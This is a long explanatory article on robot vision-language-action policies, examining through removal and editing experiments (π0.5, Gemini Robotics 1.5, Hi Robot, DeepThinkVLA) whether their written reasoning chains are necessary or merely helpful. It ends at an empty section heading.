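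Now suppose the tray has two rows of three slots and holds five blocks, and the robot can only slide a neighbouring block into the free slot. Whether a slide is good now depends on where later slides lead, and some arrangements take 21 slides to solve, so the robot may need to write out the steps. But only 360 arrangements can be reached from any given start, so a network could memorise the best slide for each. A four-by-four tray with fifteen blocks has about ten trillion, too many to memorise realistically. People solve these puzzles by rules, one row at a time, so whether the task needs multi-step reasoning also depends on whether the robot has to find a short solution or just any solution. An evaluator who is unsure can make the puzzle bigger and check whether the policy's performance drops faster without its reasoning text than with it.

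Searching a cabinet for scissors doesn't take a long calculation. The robot opens a drawer, looks inside, closes it and tries another. But once the drawer is closed, the cabinet looks the same as before, so a policy that relies on the current image may open that drawer again. A note such as "top two drawers checked" would prevent this if the policy carried it forward, but a policy that wrote a new chain of reasoning from each image would have nothing to base the note on.

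The robot could also search the cabinet without notes. If it left the checked drawers slightly open, it could see which ones it had already searched. If it always worked from top to bottom, the position of its arm might be enough to show which drawer came next.

π0.5 has had trouble with drawers too. Black and colleagues report that it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. They attribute this to the stage that writes the subtasks, which they describe as easily distracted, so it may not be a failure of memory. But they also note that the policy takes in relatively little context, and that more memory could help with tasks such as remembering where objects are stored.

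### Why a long task may need little reasoning

A robot can work for ten minutes without facing a difficult decision. If it has to move forty plates from a kitchen counter to a sink, the camera shows one fewer plate on the counter after each trip. The counter holds the result of the earlier steps where the next forward pass can read it, as written tokens do for a text model. A language model adding sixteen numbers has no such external record, so it has to write down its running total.

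This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and it is incomplete. A long task gives a policy more chances to pick the wrong object, and written subtasks might reduce these errors even if the policy could do the task without them. A policy also has to turn an instruction such as "clean the bedroom" into specific movements, and it may do this better in two stages than in one.

A direct test would keep the task length the same and vary only what the camera can see. The robot could search a cabinet with solid drawer fronts and then one with glass fronts, each time with and without notes from its earlier steps. If the argument is right, the notes should help much more when the fronts are solid.

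Developers have run less direct tests, in which they switch off or replace the planning text and measure how much of a long task the robot completes.

### Household tasks without written subtasks

Black and colleagues compared seven methods of choosing subtasks for π0.5. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed. It earned points for each stage, such as one point for picking up a dish and another for putting it in the sink. Each method had 10 trials per task, or 40 in all. The rooms were new to the robot, but all four tasks were in its training data.

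The table shows five of the seven versions.

| Version | Training included subtask labels? | Source of the subtask during the trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy | Yes | The policy writes it | Best |
| No written subtask | Yes | None; the overall instruction goes to the action stage | Second best |
| No subtask training | No | None; the overall instruction goes to the action stage | Significantly worse |
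| Human planner | Yes | An expert gives it | Below the full policy |
| GPT-4 as planner | Yes | GPT-4 picks it from a list of common labels | Worst |

The second row is the most informative. This version learned to predict subtasks such as "pick up the pillow" during training but wrote none during the trials, and it still came second. Black and colleagues conclude that writing the subtask helps somewhat, but that a significant portion of the benefit comes from having subtask labels in the training data. Much of the robot's performance therefore did not require a written subtask.

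This is roughly what we would expect from the three questions. The state of the dishes, the laundry and the bed shows how far the robot has got. But none of the four tasks involves a long calculation or a search through closed drawers, so the experiment can't show whether writing matters more when the answers to those questions are different.

The other two versions in the comparison wrote their own subtasks but were each trained without one kind of data. One had no web data. The other had no examples of people talking the robot through a task step by step, although these made up only about 11% of the examples for choosing subtasks on mobile robots. Both did significantly worse than the full policy and ranked below the version that wrote nothing. All seven versions used the same action stage, so a badly chosen subtask seems to be worse than none. The text in those two versions probably affected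 the robot's actions without improving them.

In the version without written subtasks, Black and colleagues replaced the subtask with the overall instruction, because deleting it outright would have left the arm without a goal. This substitution may work well for "put the dishes in the sink", which the policy was trained on, and less well for an unfamiliar request.

The two stages also use different cameras. The stage that writes the subtask uses all four, including one that faces backwards, while the action stage uses only the forward camera and the two on the wrists. If the laundry basket is behind the robot, the subtask could give the action stage information it has no other way to get. An evaluator should therefore check what is outside the action stage's camera views.

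A subtask is also very short. "Pick up the plate" is only a handful of tokens, which by Merrill and Sabharwal's results add very little serial computation. Any benefit π0.5 gets from writing its subtasks is therefore unlikely to come from having room for a long calculation. Chen and colleagues' finding that empty thinking tokens did not help a robot policy supports this.

### Thinking on and off in Gemini Robotics 1.5

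Google DeepMind's results are more favourable to written reasoning. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a policy that can write its thoughts before it acts. A typical thought names the next step, such as picking up a tennis ball with the left hand, and then describes the motion of each arm. The team tested the policy with and without thinking on three kinds of real robot, two with a pair of arms and one humanoid.

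Most of the test tasks combined several simple ones, usually in a fixed order. For "Open the middle drawer, then left, then right", the robot scored 0.3 for opening the middle drawer first, 0.6 for then opening the left one, and 1 for opening all three in order. The team reports considerably higher scores with thinking on.

In principle, many of these tasks don't need written reasoning, because the scene shows what remains to be done. If the middle drawer is open and the other two are closed, the left one is next. When the robot packs a stress ball and then some socks into a bag, it can see which of them is still on the table. The improvement is therefore evidence that text can help even when the scene shows progress, but it doesn't show that the text was necessary.

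The team's explanation is that thinking splits a hard translation into two easier ones. The policy first turns "sort the clothes" into a specific instruction, such as moving the gripper left towards the clothes, then turns that instruction into motor commands. The first step draws on what the model learned from text and images, and the second is a simpler mapping to learn. This explanation doesn't depend on long calculations. Another possibility is that the policy had come to rely on having its thoughts in the input, so it did worse without them, whatever the task required.

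One of the team's examples fits the argument about looking again. The humanoid was packing a water bottle when the bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. Its next thought was to pick the bottle up with its left hand. The new image was enough to prompt this step, which no plan written at the start could have included.

The team also tested eight harder tasks. Some required a web search, for example to check which foods contain nuts. Others required memory, such as swapping a can of sardines with a yellow bottle. Once the robot has moved the sardines, the scene no longer shows where they started. On these tasks the thinking policy alone reached at most 44% progress, while a system that used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as a separate planning model often came close to 80%.

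The quality of the planner made a large difference. Wrong plans or instructions caused failures in 25.5% of cases with the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner, compared with 9% with the specialised planner. Movement failures fell only from 13% to 9%. But the planner was a larger model and could search the web, so the gap between 44% and 80% doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

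Tests in which the planning model answered questions about images, without moving a robot, give a cleaner comparison. Its average score on 15 benchmarks of spatial and physical understanding was 59.6 with thinking on and 53.7 with thinking off, but the results varied a lot between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Bench | Points at things in an image | 73.3 | 71.6 |
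| PixMo Count | Counts objects by pointing at them | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| RoboSpatial, question version | Answers questions about spatial relations | 57.7 | 79.3 |
| BLINK | Answers questions about images | 65.2 | 57.8 |

Thinking raised the average score across four pointing benchmarks from 47.1 to 52.6. The gains came from three that test spatial pointing, where a request might be to point to the space left of a cup. Thinking made little difference on the fourth, Point-Bench, perhaps because finding an object often takes only one look. It also helped with counting on PixMo Count, where a model has to keep track of what it has already counted, but the score on the counting part of Point-Bench was 86.8 with or without it. On BLINK, thinking lowered the model's score. A task's name is evidently a poor guide to whether reasoning will help, so an evaluator has to check each case.

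### When the arm receives only a text command

In some systems, the written text matters because of how developers have connected the parts. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, use two models. The first sees the camera images and the user's request, and writes a short command such as "pick up one slice of bread". The second sees the images, the state of the robot's body and the command, and moves the arm. In symbols, with *ℓ* for the user's request, *c* for the command, *I* for the images, *q* for the state of the body and *A* for the action chunk:

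first model: p(c | I, ℓ)

second model: p(A | I, c, q)

The request *ℓ* doesn't appear in the second line. If a user asks for a sandwich and mentions an allergy to pickles, the arm can avoid the pickles only if the commands leave them out. The first model writes a new command every second and whenever the user speaks.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. The person scoring the trials did not know which method was running. A single model that had trained on the same artificially generated requests but wrote no commands did worse than the two-model system. For example, when the user asked it to clear away only the yellowish things, it often cleared away everything.

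Deciding whether a cup is yellowish doesn't take a long calculation, and the robot can see the cup. By the three questions, it should be able to do this without writing anything, but the version that wrote nothing often failed. A policy can therefore depend on text for a task that doesn't require it, perhaps because it never learned in training to connect unusual requests directly with movements. The two-model system also had an extra model with about three billion parameters, so its size may explain part of its advantage.

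When a human expert typed the commands, the arm performed almost without error, so most of the failures came from choosing the wrong command rather than carrying it out. When GPT-4o replaced the first model, it sometimes gave nonsensical commands, including one to pick up the "bermuda triangle". In the π0.5 experiment, however, the policy's own subtasks led to better results than a human expert's. Its subtask stage may have learned which commands the arm carries out well, which a human observer would have to guess.

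Deleting the commands in a system like Hi Robot would make it fail at almost any task, even putting corn in a pot, because the arm would have no instruction. An evaluator who saw only that failure might conclude that the task needs multi-step reasoning. Giving the arm the user's original request instead, as Black and colleagues did with π0.5, would help show whether the task needs that reasoning or the arm failed only because it had no instruction.

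## Removing the reasoning and measuring what is lost

An evaluator can test whether a policy needs its written reasoning by running it without any and counting how many more tasks it fails. The count is easy to get but hard to interpret. A robot might fail without its text because it was using the text to decide what to do, or because the policy had never acted without text. And if the robot succeeds, learning to write the text may still have made it good at the task.

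### Training on chains and writing them

Developers choose whether to train a policy on reasoning chains, and evaluators can often choose whether the policy generates them at run time, which gives four combinations.

| | Writes nothing at run time | Writes a chain at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without chains | Plain policy | Usually impossible, because the policy never learned to write chains |
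| Trained with chains | Reasoning policy with its text off | Reasoning policy with its text on |

To measure how much a policy depends on its text at run time, an evaluator compares the same trained network with its text on and off. To measure what the network gained from training on chains, the evaluator compares the plain policy with the reasoning policy while its text is off, since neither of them writes anything. The difference that most papers report is the sum of the two:

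(text on − plain) = (text on − text off) + (text off − plain)

Suppose a plain policy succeeds 70% of the time and a reasoning policy 80%. If the reasoning policy still scores 80% with its text turned off, the whole gain came from training. If it drops to 70%, the whole gain came from writing the text at run time. If it drops to 60%, the policy relies on text even for things a plain policy can do without it. The reasoning policy's 10-point advantage over the plain policy is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to determine whether the text matters at run time.

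*VLA-Thinker* (2026) describes a policy that can look at the image again while it reasons, and credits that reasoning with raising the LIBERO score from 91.0% to 97.5%. The 91.0% is the score of OpenVLA-OFT, a separate policy that outputs actions directly. VLA-Thinker's training also included reinforcement learning, so the gain of 6.5 percentage points may combine the effects of the reasoning text, the training data and the training method.

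An evaluator could try to fill the empty cell by giving a plain policy reasoning chains from another model. But the policy never learned to use such text, so a poor result would be weak evidence that the text was useless.

### Teaching a policy to act with or without text

Turning the text off is a fairer test if the policy was trained to act without it, as it is with reasoning dropout. For each training example, Chen and colleagues pick a random number between zero and the number of reasoning steps, leave out that many steps, and put the rest before the action. At run time, the evaluator can start the policy's output either at the reasoning or at the label that introduces the action.

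In *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) train a policy with three modes. A word in the input sets whether the policy acts at once, thinks first, or follows text that someone else supplies. Half of the training examples use the thinking mode and a quarter use each of the others. They report similar performance across the modes and conclude that reasoning chains help mainly by improving what the network learns.

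Both methods also change what the evaluator is measuring, because a policy that practises without text is less likely to need it. Developers use dropout partly for this reason, and *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses it so that the policy doesn't come to need text before every action. If a policy trained with dropout does well without text, the text isn't necessary for those tasks, but a policy that has always written before acting might still fail without it.

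Dropout doesn't have to make a policy worse. In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026), legged robots navigated best with a dropout rate of 50% in the first stage of training.

### Three explanations for why chains help

Chen and colleagues designed a set of training recipes to find out why chains improve robot policies. They considered three hypotheses.

The first hypothesis is that chains improve the network's *representations*, the internal features it uses to describe a scene. If so, training on chains should help even when the policy writes none at run time. Chen and colleagues tested this with reasoning dropout and two other recipes. In pre-training, the network learns to write chains and then to act. In co-training, it learns both at once from separate examples, so its actions never follow a chain.

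The second is that chains provide a *curriculum*. Learning which movement goes with "move left" is easier than working out the movement from an image alone, so the network could start with the easier problem. The recipe for this, called scaffolding, supplies the chain as input in some training examples but never teaches the network to write it. The policy acts without chains at run time.

The third is that chains increase *expressivity*, the range of calculations a network can perform. To test whether extra tokens alone would help, Chen and colleagues replaced the chain with a row of identical dots, which they call thinking tokens. Lanham and colleagues did much the same with a text model.

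These experiments used MiniVLA, a policy with about one billion parameters, on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. Besides the standard tasks, they included a version in which objects started in unfamiliar positions and another that also added irrelevant objects. Each policy made 13,500 attempts in total.

| Training recipe | Text at run time | Standard tasks | Average of three versions | Change from plain policy |
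|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | None | 82.0% | 67.4% | |
| Full reasoning | Chain | 90.8% | 76.6% | +9.2 pp |
| Reasoning dropout | None | 89.4% | 76.4% | +9.0 pp |
| Reasoning pre-training | None | 87.1% | 72.8% | +5.4 pp |
| Scaffolding | None | 84.1% | 70.3% | +2.9 pp |
| Reasoning co-training | None | 84.2% | 69.3% | +1.9 pp |
| Thinking tokens | Dots | 79–80% | 63–64% | −3.8 pp |

The policy trained with reasoning dropout did almost as well without generating any reasoning as the full-reasoning policy did with a chain before every action chunk. The two policies were trained separately, so comparing them isn't quite a removal test. But Chen and colleagues also turned the reasoning text back on in the dropout policy, and report that this policy performed best on LIBERO-90 with or without the text. On these tasks, the chains were functional but not necessary.

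The results support the first hypothesis best, but co-training helped much less than pre-training, even though the co-trained network saw roughly twice as many reasoning examples. Chen and colleagues suspect that the co-trained network learned to write and to act with largely separate parameters, so better features for writing did little for its actions. A pre-trained network learns to write first, so it has to build its actions on the features it already has. They haven't examined the networks' internals to check this explanation.

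The scaffolding results give some support to the idea of a curriculum. Scaffolding differs from dropout only in that the network doesn't learn to write the reasoning, and it scored 6.1 percentage points lower on average. Most of the benefit of dropout therefore came from learning to produce the reasoning, even though the policy produced none during the test.

The dots are weaker evidence against the third hypothesis than they may seem, because the network can't store intermediate results in them as it can in written steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Their result suggests that MiniVLA didn't need more room to calculate on these tasks, but the sliding-block puzzle might be different.

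### When the text still mattered

Chen and colleagues repeated the most promising recipes on a real WidowX arm with OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter policy trained on BridgeData V2. Here, generating the reasoning text at run time made a large difference. Full reasoning succeeded in 77.5% of trials, reasoning pre-training in 69.4%, reasoning dropout in 60.4% and the plain policy in 50.5%.

For the dropout policy, Chen and colleagues turned off the text in the reasoning policy that Zawalski and colleagues had released, instead of training a new one. That policy's training had already included acting without text, because many of the Bridge recordings had no reasoning labels. The scores of 77.5% and 60.4% therefore appear to come from the same network, which makes this a proper test of removing the reasoning.

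| | Plain policy | Trained on chains, text off | Text on | Gain from training | Gain from run-time text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90, average of three versions | 67.4% | 76.4% | 76.6% | 9.0 pp | 0.2 pp |
| Bridge, real robot | 50.5% | 60.4% | 77.5% | 9.9 pp | 17.1 pp |

Training on chains helped about as much in both settings, but writing them helped far more on Bridge. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to Bridge's greater variety. LIBERO-90 has only 90 tasks, and the plans and object labels for each one hardly change, so the network can memorise what the chain would contain. Bridge covers thousands of tasks, and the evaluation included objects that the policy had never seen.

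When the robot failed without its text, it had usually picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. In two of Chen and colleagues' examples, the target was an unfamiliar object, and with text the policy drew a box around it and then grasped it. In another, the robot had to put something on a raised target. It hit the platform and the pot without text, but lifted its arm high enough with text. On tasks with raised targets, it succeeded in 58.3% of trials with text and 25.0% without. When it had to reach for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, it succeeded in 66.7% with text and 22.2% without.

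The text didn't help on every task. When the robot had to move a mushroom or a carrot to the left or right of the other, it succeeded in 75% of trials with the text and 100% without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy had already learned left and right from the instructions in the Bridge data, which use those words often. Each task had only a few trials, so the individual percentages are rough.

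The overall drop of 17.1 pp is probably too large to be chance, since each policy made about 111 attempts and the standard error of each score is 4 to 5 pp. But the drop may overstate how much these tasks require text, because the pre-trained policy also wrote nothing and scored 8.1 pp below full reasoning, a gap that chance could plausibly explain. A network can depend on its text because of how it learned, even if another network trained on the same recordings can do the tasks without it.

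Writing out the reasoning also takes time. Chen and colleagues report 1 to 1.2 actions per second with full reasoning, compared with 3.5 or more without it. These figures understate the slowdown because the reasoning policy ran on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, with software that speeds up the model, while the policies without text ran on a 4090, a consumer graphics card, without that software. On a 4090 without the software, the reasoning policy ran at only 0.3 to 0.5 actions per second, so the real difference is closer to tenfold.

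Speed can also distort a removal test on a real robot, because a policy reacts sooner when it doesn't write out its reasoning. This matters little if a carrot is lying still on a table, but if the carrot is rolling off, the faster reaction could make up for what the robot loses by not reasoning. The evaluator might then conclude that the text had no effect.

### How DeepThinkVLA learns to write and act

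*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) reports a more complete set of comparisons. Its starting policy, π0-FAST, outputs actions one token at a time without writing any reasoning, and it succeeded in 85.5% of LIBERO runs. When the researchers trained it to write reasoning chains through the same token-by-token process, its success rate fell to 81.3% and each decision took four times as long.

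Yin and colleagues think the two kinds of output interfered with each other. Each word in a sentence depends on the words before it, but a robot's forward movement and the rotation of its gripper can be computed at the same time. DeepThinkVLA therefore writes its reasoning chain one token at a time, then fills in all 70 numbers of an action chunk (10 movements of seven numbers each) in a single pass. In that pass, each position can draw on the images, the instruction, the chain and the other positions. This version reached 96.8%.

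Most of that improvement doesn't come from the reasoning. When Yin and colleagues trained the new design without any chains, it still scored 92.7%. Adding chains raised the score by 4.1 percentage points in the new design but lowered it by 4.2 in the old one, so someone who tested only the old design would have concluded that reasoning makes robots worse.

The training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the policy imitates about 273,000 frames from recorded demonstrations, each with a chain that a vision-language model wrote. In the reinforcement learning stage, it attempts tasks in simulation and receives a reward for success, plus a small reward for keeping the chain in the right format. It gets nothing for the content of its reasoning. The policy attempts each task several times, and training scores attempt *i* by comparing its reward *R* with the rest of the group:

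score of attempt *i* = (*Rᵢ* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Every token in the attempt receives this score, whether it is part of the reasoning chain or a movement. Yin and colleagues argue that this ties the reasoning to successful action. It could, but it also reinforces text that had no effect. If the robot picks up the butter after writing an irrelevant sentence about the basket, training makes both the movement and the sentence more likely.

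### Turning off DeepThinkVLA's text

To run DeepThinkVLA without its reasoning, Yin and colleagues put placeholders where the reasoning tokens would be. They also trained a version that never saw reasoning chains in either stage. This let them compare three conditions, both before and after reinforcement learning: trained and run with reasoning, trained with reasoning but run without it, and trained and run without it.

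| Average on LIBERO | Trained without chains | Trained with chains, chain masked | Trained with chains, chain written |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 92.7% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.8% | 96.5% | 97.0% |

After reinforcement learning, the policy with reasoning chains beat the one without by 3.2 percentage points. Yin and colleagues credit the reasoning pathway, which is correct if that includes its effect on training. But 2.7 points of the gain remained when the chain was masked, so the text contributed 0.5 points at run time, or about 10 runs in 2,000.

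The text may matter more in LIBERO-Long, where each task has several stages. The policy scored 90.2% when trained without chains, 93.6% with its chain masked and 96.2% with its chain written. The difference between masking and writing the chain is 13 runs out of 500, which suggests that the text helps but could be partly luck.

Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, ran DeepThinkVLA independently and used a different method to remove the text, leaving the space for reasoning empty. The policy succeeded in 93.0% of runs with its reasoning and 92.7% without it. When they added heavy noise to the camera images, it succeeded in 92.7% with reasoning and 91.2% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. With noisy images, the data are compatible with anything from a slight harm to a benefit of about 3.5 percentage points from writing the reasoning.

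### The test with changed joint limits

Yin and colleagues' main evidence that the text matters comes from a harder test, in which they changed the simulated arm's joint limits so that the robot had to carry out the same plans with different movements.

| Policy | Standard | Changed joint limits | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, no reasoning | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 pp |
| DeepThinkVLA, supervised only, chain written | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 pp |
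| DeepThinkVLA, supervised only, chain masked | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 pp |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning, chain written | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 pp |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning, chain masked | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 pp |

The supervised policy lost about as much as the policy with no reasoning. Yin and colleagues infer that its chains were "fake reasoning", which copied the style of the training text without influencing the actions. The loss was smaller after reinforcement learning, and masking the chain made it larger again. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning turned decorative text into text that guides the robot.

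Reinforcement learning reduced the loss from 32.0 to 24.4 pp, but only part of that 7.6 pp improvement depended on the reasoning text at run time. Masking the chain raised the loss to 27.7 pp, undoing 3.3 pp of the improvement. The other 4.3 pp, more than half, remained without the text.

Even this calculation overstates the text's contribution, because masking also hurt the supervised policy. With changed joint limits, masking lowered its success rate by 4.3 pp, compared with 3.8 pp after reinforcement learning. By this measure, reinforcement learning did not make the text more useful, although it was supposed to have made it relevant. Among the masked policies, which had no reasoning text, reinforcement learning raised success by 8.3 pp, from 60.5% to 68.8%. This was slightly more than the 7.8 pp it added when the policies wrote their chains.

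The reasoning text seems to add about 4 percentage points when the arm has to move in unfamiliar ways, both before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made the robot better at coping with the new joint limits, but there is little sign that it did so by making the robot use its reasoning more. Training on reasoning chains might still have helped reinforcement learning to work. Testing this would require running the version trained without chains under the changed limits. π0-FAST isn't a good substitute because its design also differs.

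The comparison with π0-FAST is also weak evidence that the supervised chains are fake. The two policies lost similar amounts, but the supervised one still succeeded 10.9 percentage points more often under the new limits. The masked run could test whether the text had any influence, but similar losses don't show that it had none.

All of these results come from simulation. On a real two-armed robot, Yin and colleagues used only supervised training because learning by trial and error could have been unsafe. They didn't report a run on that robot with the reasoning chain masked.

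### What goes in place of the missing text

When a policy's reasoning is removed, something has to take its place. Yin and colleagues don't specify which placeholders they used or how many. If the placeholders took up as many positions as the reasoning chain did, the network lost the words but kept some of the extra computation, much as with Chen and colleagues' dots. If there was only one placeholder, it lost both. The masked policy took about an eighth as long per decision as the one that wrote out its reasoning, so it evidently didn't generate a chain before the masking.

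Placeholders and empty chains both give DeepThinkVLA an input unlike those it saw in training, where a reasoning chain always came before the action. Trinh and colleagues note this problem with their own empty chains and suggest comparing the results with those of a policy that has learned to skip its reasoning. The problem seems to have been minor on the standard LIBERO tasks, where both kinds of removal lowered success by half a percentage point or less. But part of the loss of about 4 percentage points under changed joint limits could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

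Success without the reasoning text is therefore easier to interpret than failure. If a robot does as well when an unfamiliar blank replaces its reasoning, it didn't need the reasoning for those tasks. If it does worse, the unfamiliar blank may be the cause, so an evaluator should remove the text in more than one way, or retrain the policy with the reasoning sometimes left out, and see whether the loss remains.

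Easy tasks cause the opposite error because they leave little room for the text to help. A policy that succeeds in 97% of 2,000 runs fails only 60 times, and some of those failures will be poor grasps that no reasoning text could prevent. RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with two-armed tasks, would be a better test because DeepThinkVLA succeeds there only 59.3% of the time. Yin and colleagues report that reinforcement learning helped, but they give no result with the chain masked.

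A removal test can also miss reasoning that the policy follows when it is present. With placeholders in place of DeepThinkVLA's reasoning, success on LIBERO was 96.5%, but when Yin and colleagues used random text instead, it fell to 85.1%. Almost all of the drop was in two suites, LIBERO-Long, where success fell to 87.8%, and LIBERO-Goal, where it fell to 60.2% and only language determines which task the robot should do. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policy uses a coherent chain when it has one and otherwise relies on the images. Some of the drop may be confusion, since random text is also unfamiliar. But in the run where Trinh and colleagues changed one object name, the robot lifted the wrong object, which suggests that the policy also acts on what the text means.

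## Editing the reasoning and watching whether the robot follows

Deleting a robot's written reasoning may simply disrupt the policy, but an edit can change the information in the text and almost nothing else. Replacing "stove" with "plate", for example, preserves the reasoning's length, format and grammar, so any change in the robot's behaviour probably comes from the changed word.

An edit also lets an evaluator predict what the robot should do next. If the robot reaches for the plate when the edited text contains "plate", it has probably used the text.

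Editing the reasoning can also disrupt a policy simply because the edit conflicts with the instruction, which still mentions the stove. An evaluator can account for this by also pairing a wrong instruction with correct reasoning. If disruption were the only effect, the correct reasoning shouldn't help.

### Swapping object names in DeepThinkVLA

Trinh and colleagues did both with DeepThinkVLA. They wrote a rule that replaces every mention of each object in a text with a random object name from a list of 29. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The rule works equally well on instructions and reasoning chains, whereas shuffling sentences would not change a one-sentence instruction.

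They tested four combinations on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, with 600 simulated runs each.

| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the policy from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the policy from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

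For the last combination, they ran the policy twice at every decision. The first time, it received the image and the correct instruction, and they kept its chain but discarded its movements. The second time, it received the image, the swapped instruction and that chain. The correct instruction could therefore affect the movement only through the chain. The image couldn't reveal the task, because all ten tasks share one scene.

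Swapping the instruction and letting the policy reason from the new one lowered success from 97.3% to 11.5%, a loss of 85.8 percentage points. Supplying the correct reasoning chain raised success to 59.3%, recovering 47.8 points, or about 56% of the loss. Success rose on all ten tasks, but the gains varied widely. Success went from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove, and from 0% to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

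DeepThinkVLA's text therefore influences the robot's actions on these tasks. The text may still not be necessary, since deleting it barely affected success on the standard LIBERO tasks. A correct instruction already names the object the policy needs.

### A smaller recovery than predicted

Before running the last combination, Trinh and colleagues predicted in writing that success would be 5 to 15 points below the 97.3% of the unedited runs. It was 38.0 points below. They had also written down beforehand what each result would mean, and a gap this large counted against their hypothesis that the policy takes its target object from the chain rather than from the instruction.

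The policy seems to use both the chain and the instruction. Swapping names in the chain alone lowered performance by 20.8 points, and swapping them in the instruction alone lowered it by 38.0. Together these drops total 58.8 points, well short of the 85.8 points lost when both texts were wrong. Perhaps when only one text is wrong, the other partly makes up for it.

The two drops in performance are not strictly comparable, because the rule drew new replacement names for the chain in every run but only three times per task for the instruction. Trinh and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the instruction matters more, although swapping names in it lowered performance 1.8 times as much as swapping them in the chain.

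Research on text models uses a similar pair of measurements. *CASE* (2026) describes one test that changes the reasoning chain and another that looks for a bypass path, a direct route from the input to the answer. The 38.0-point loss is evidence that DeepThinkVLA has a bypass path from its instruction to its movements, though some of the loss may come from the conflict between the two texts.

The size of the recovery is also open to interpretation, because supplying the correct chain removed the wrong one, and both changes could have helped. Trinh and colleagues point out that pairing the swapped instruction with an empty chain would separate the two effects, but they didn't run this control. If the robot succeeded in, say, 25% of runs with an empty chain, 13.5 points of the recovery would come from removing the wrong text and 34.3 from adding the correct text. Removing the wrong text is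 unlikely to explain the whole recovery, because with an empty chain the robot would have no input that named its task.

The success rates also don't show what the robot did when it failed, because the simulator checked only whether it had completed the original task. Trinh and colleagues watched five runs of the stove task with swapped chains. In three of them, the replacement was a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove. In the other two, the replacement was cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot acted on the cream cheese instead.

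Five runs of one task can only suggest a pattern, but the policy may fall back on the instruction when it can't find the object named in its text. Most of the 29 names refer to objects that aren't in the LIBERO-Goal scene, so the 20.8-point drop may understate how often the robot would follow text about something it can see.

### When the image does not settle the goal

In earlier experiments, Trinh and colleagues swapped object names in the reasoning chain on all four LIBERO suites. For each suite, the table shows how much the swaps hurt performance and what the policy has to learn from language.

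| Suite | Scenes for its ten tasks | What language must supply | Success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | The goal itself | 19.3 pp |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 1 | Which of two identical bowls to put on the plate | 6.2 pp |
| LIBERO-Long | 9 | Little, since the scene mostly determines the task | 4.7 pp |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | Which object to put in the basket | 3.2 pp |

The LIBERO-Goal figure differs slightly from the 20.8 points above because they later rebuilt the software and measured it again.

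Editing the text lowers performance only slightly on LIBERO-Object, even though the text has to identify the object, possibly because each scene belongs to a single task. A policy that has learned the ten scenes may pick up the right object without using any text. LIBERO-Spatial may be poorly suited to this edit, because its instructions identify a bowl by its position relative to other objects, and the rule changes the names of those objects but not the spatial words.

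DeepThinkVLA depended most on its reasoning text where the image did not determine the goal. Turning on a stove takes no long calculation, but a camera image of a stove, a bowl and a wine bottle doesn't show what the user wants done. Because a policy can depend on its text for reasons other than serial computation, an evaluator looking for necessary text should include simple tasks in which one scene allows several goals.

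The comparison still rests on only four suites. Trinh and colleagues planned to check across all 40 tasks whether the effect was related to the number of similar objects in the scene, but they dropped the plan before calculating anything because that number did not vary within three of the suites.

### A conflicting result with the same policy

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) also edited DeepThinkVLA's reasoning but found no clear effect on success. They used LIBERO-Plus, which adds distracting objects and changes textures and lighting, and ran the same 100 episodes with each kind of text. These are six of their eight conditions.

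| Text given to the policy | Success | Action chunks with a different gripper command |
|---|---|---|
| Its own chain | 86% | |
| A correct chain | 89% | 19.1% |
| Its own chain, wrong object | 87% | 25.8% |
| Its own chain, intended action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No text | 91% | 18.6% |

The text affected the movements, but not in the way its meaning would suggest. Reversing the intended action, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", altered the gripper's commands less often than gibberish did. No edit detectably changed how close the gripper came to the target. Some of the gripper differences may only be differences in timing, because a small change early in a run can make the gripper close slightly sooner or later.

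Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct throughout, so their results are compatible with the 47.8-point recovery but conflict with the 20.8-point drop from swapping names in the chain alone.

The mix of tasks may explain part of the conflict. LIBERO-Plus draws on all four suites, and if the 100 episodes were spread evenly across them, the earlier losses would average about 8.4 points. But the 95% confidence interval for the wrong-object edit runs from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain, so an 8.4-point loss would still be unexpected. Running both kinds of edit on LIBERO-Goal from the same starting positions would help resolve the conflict.

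### Testing the edit itself

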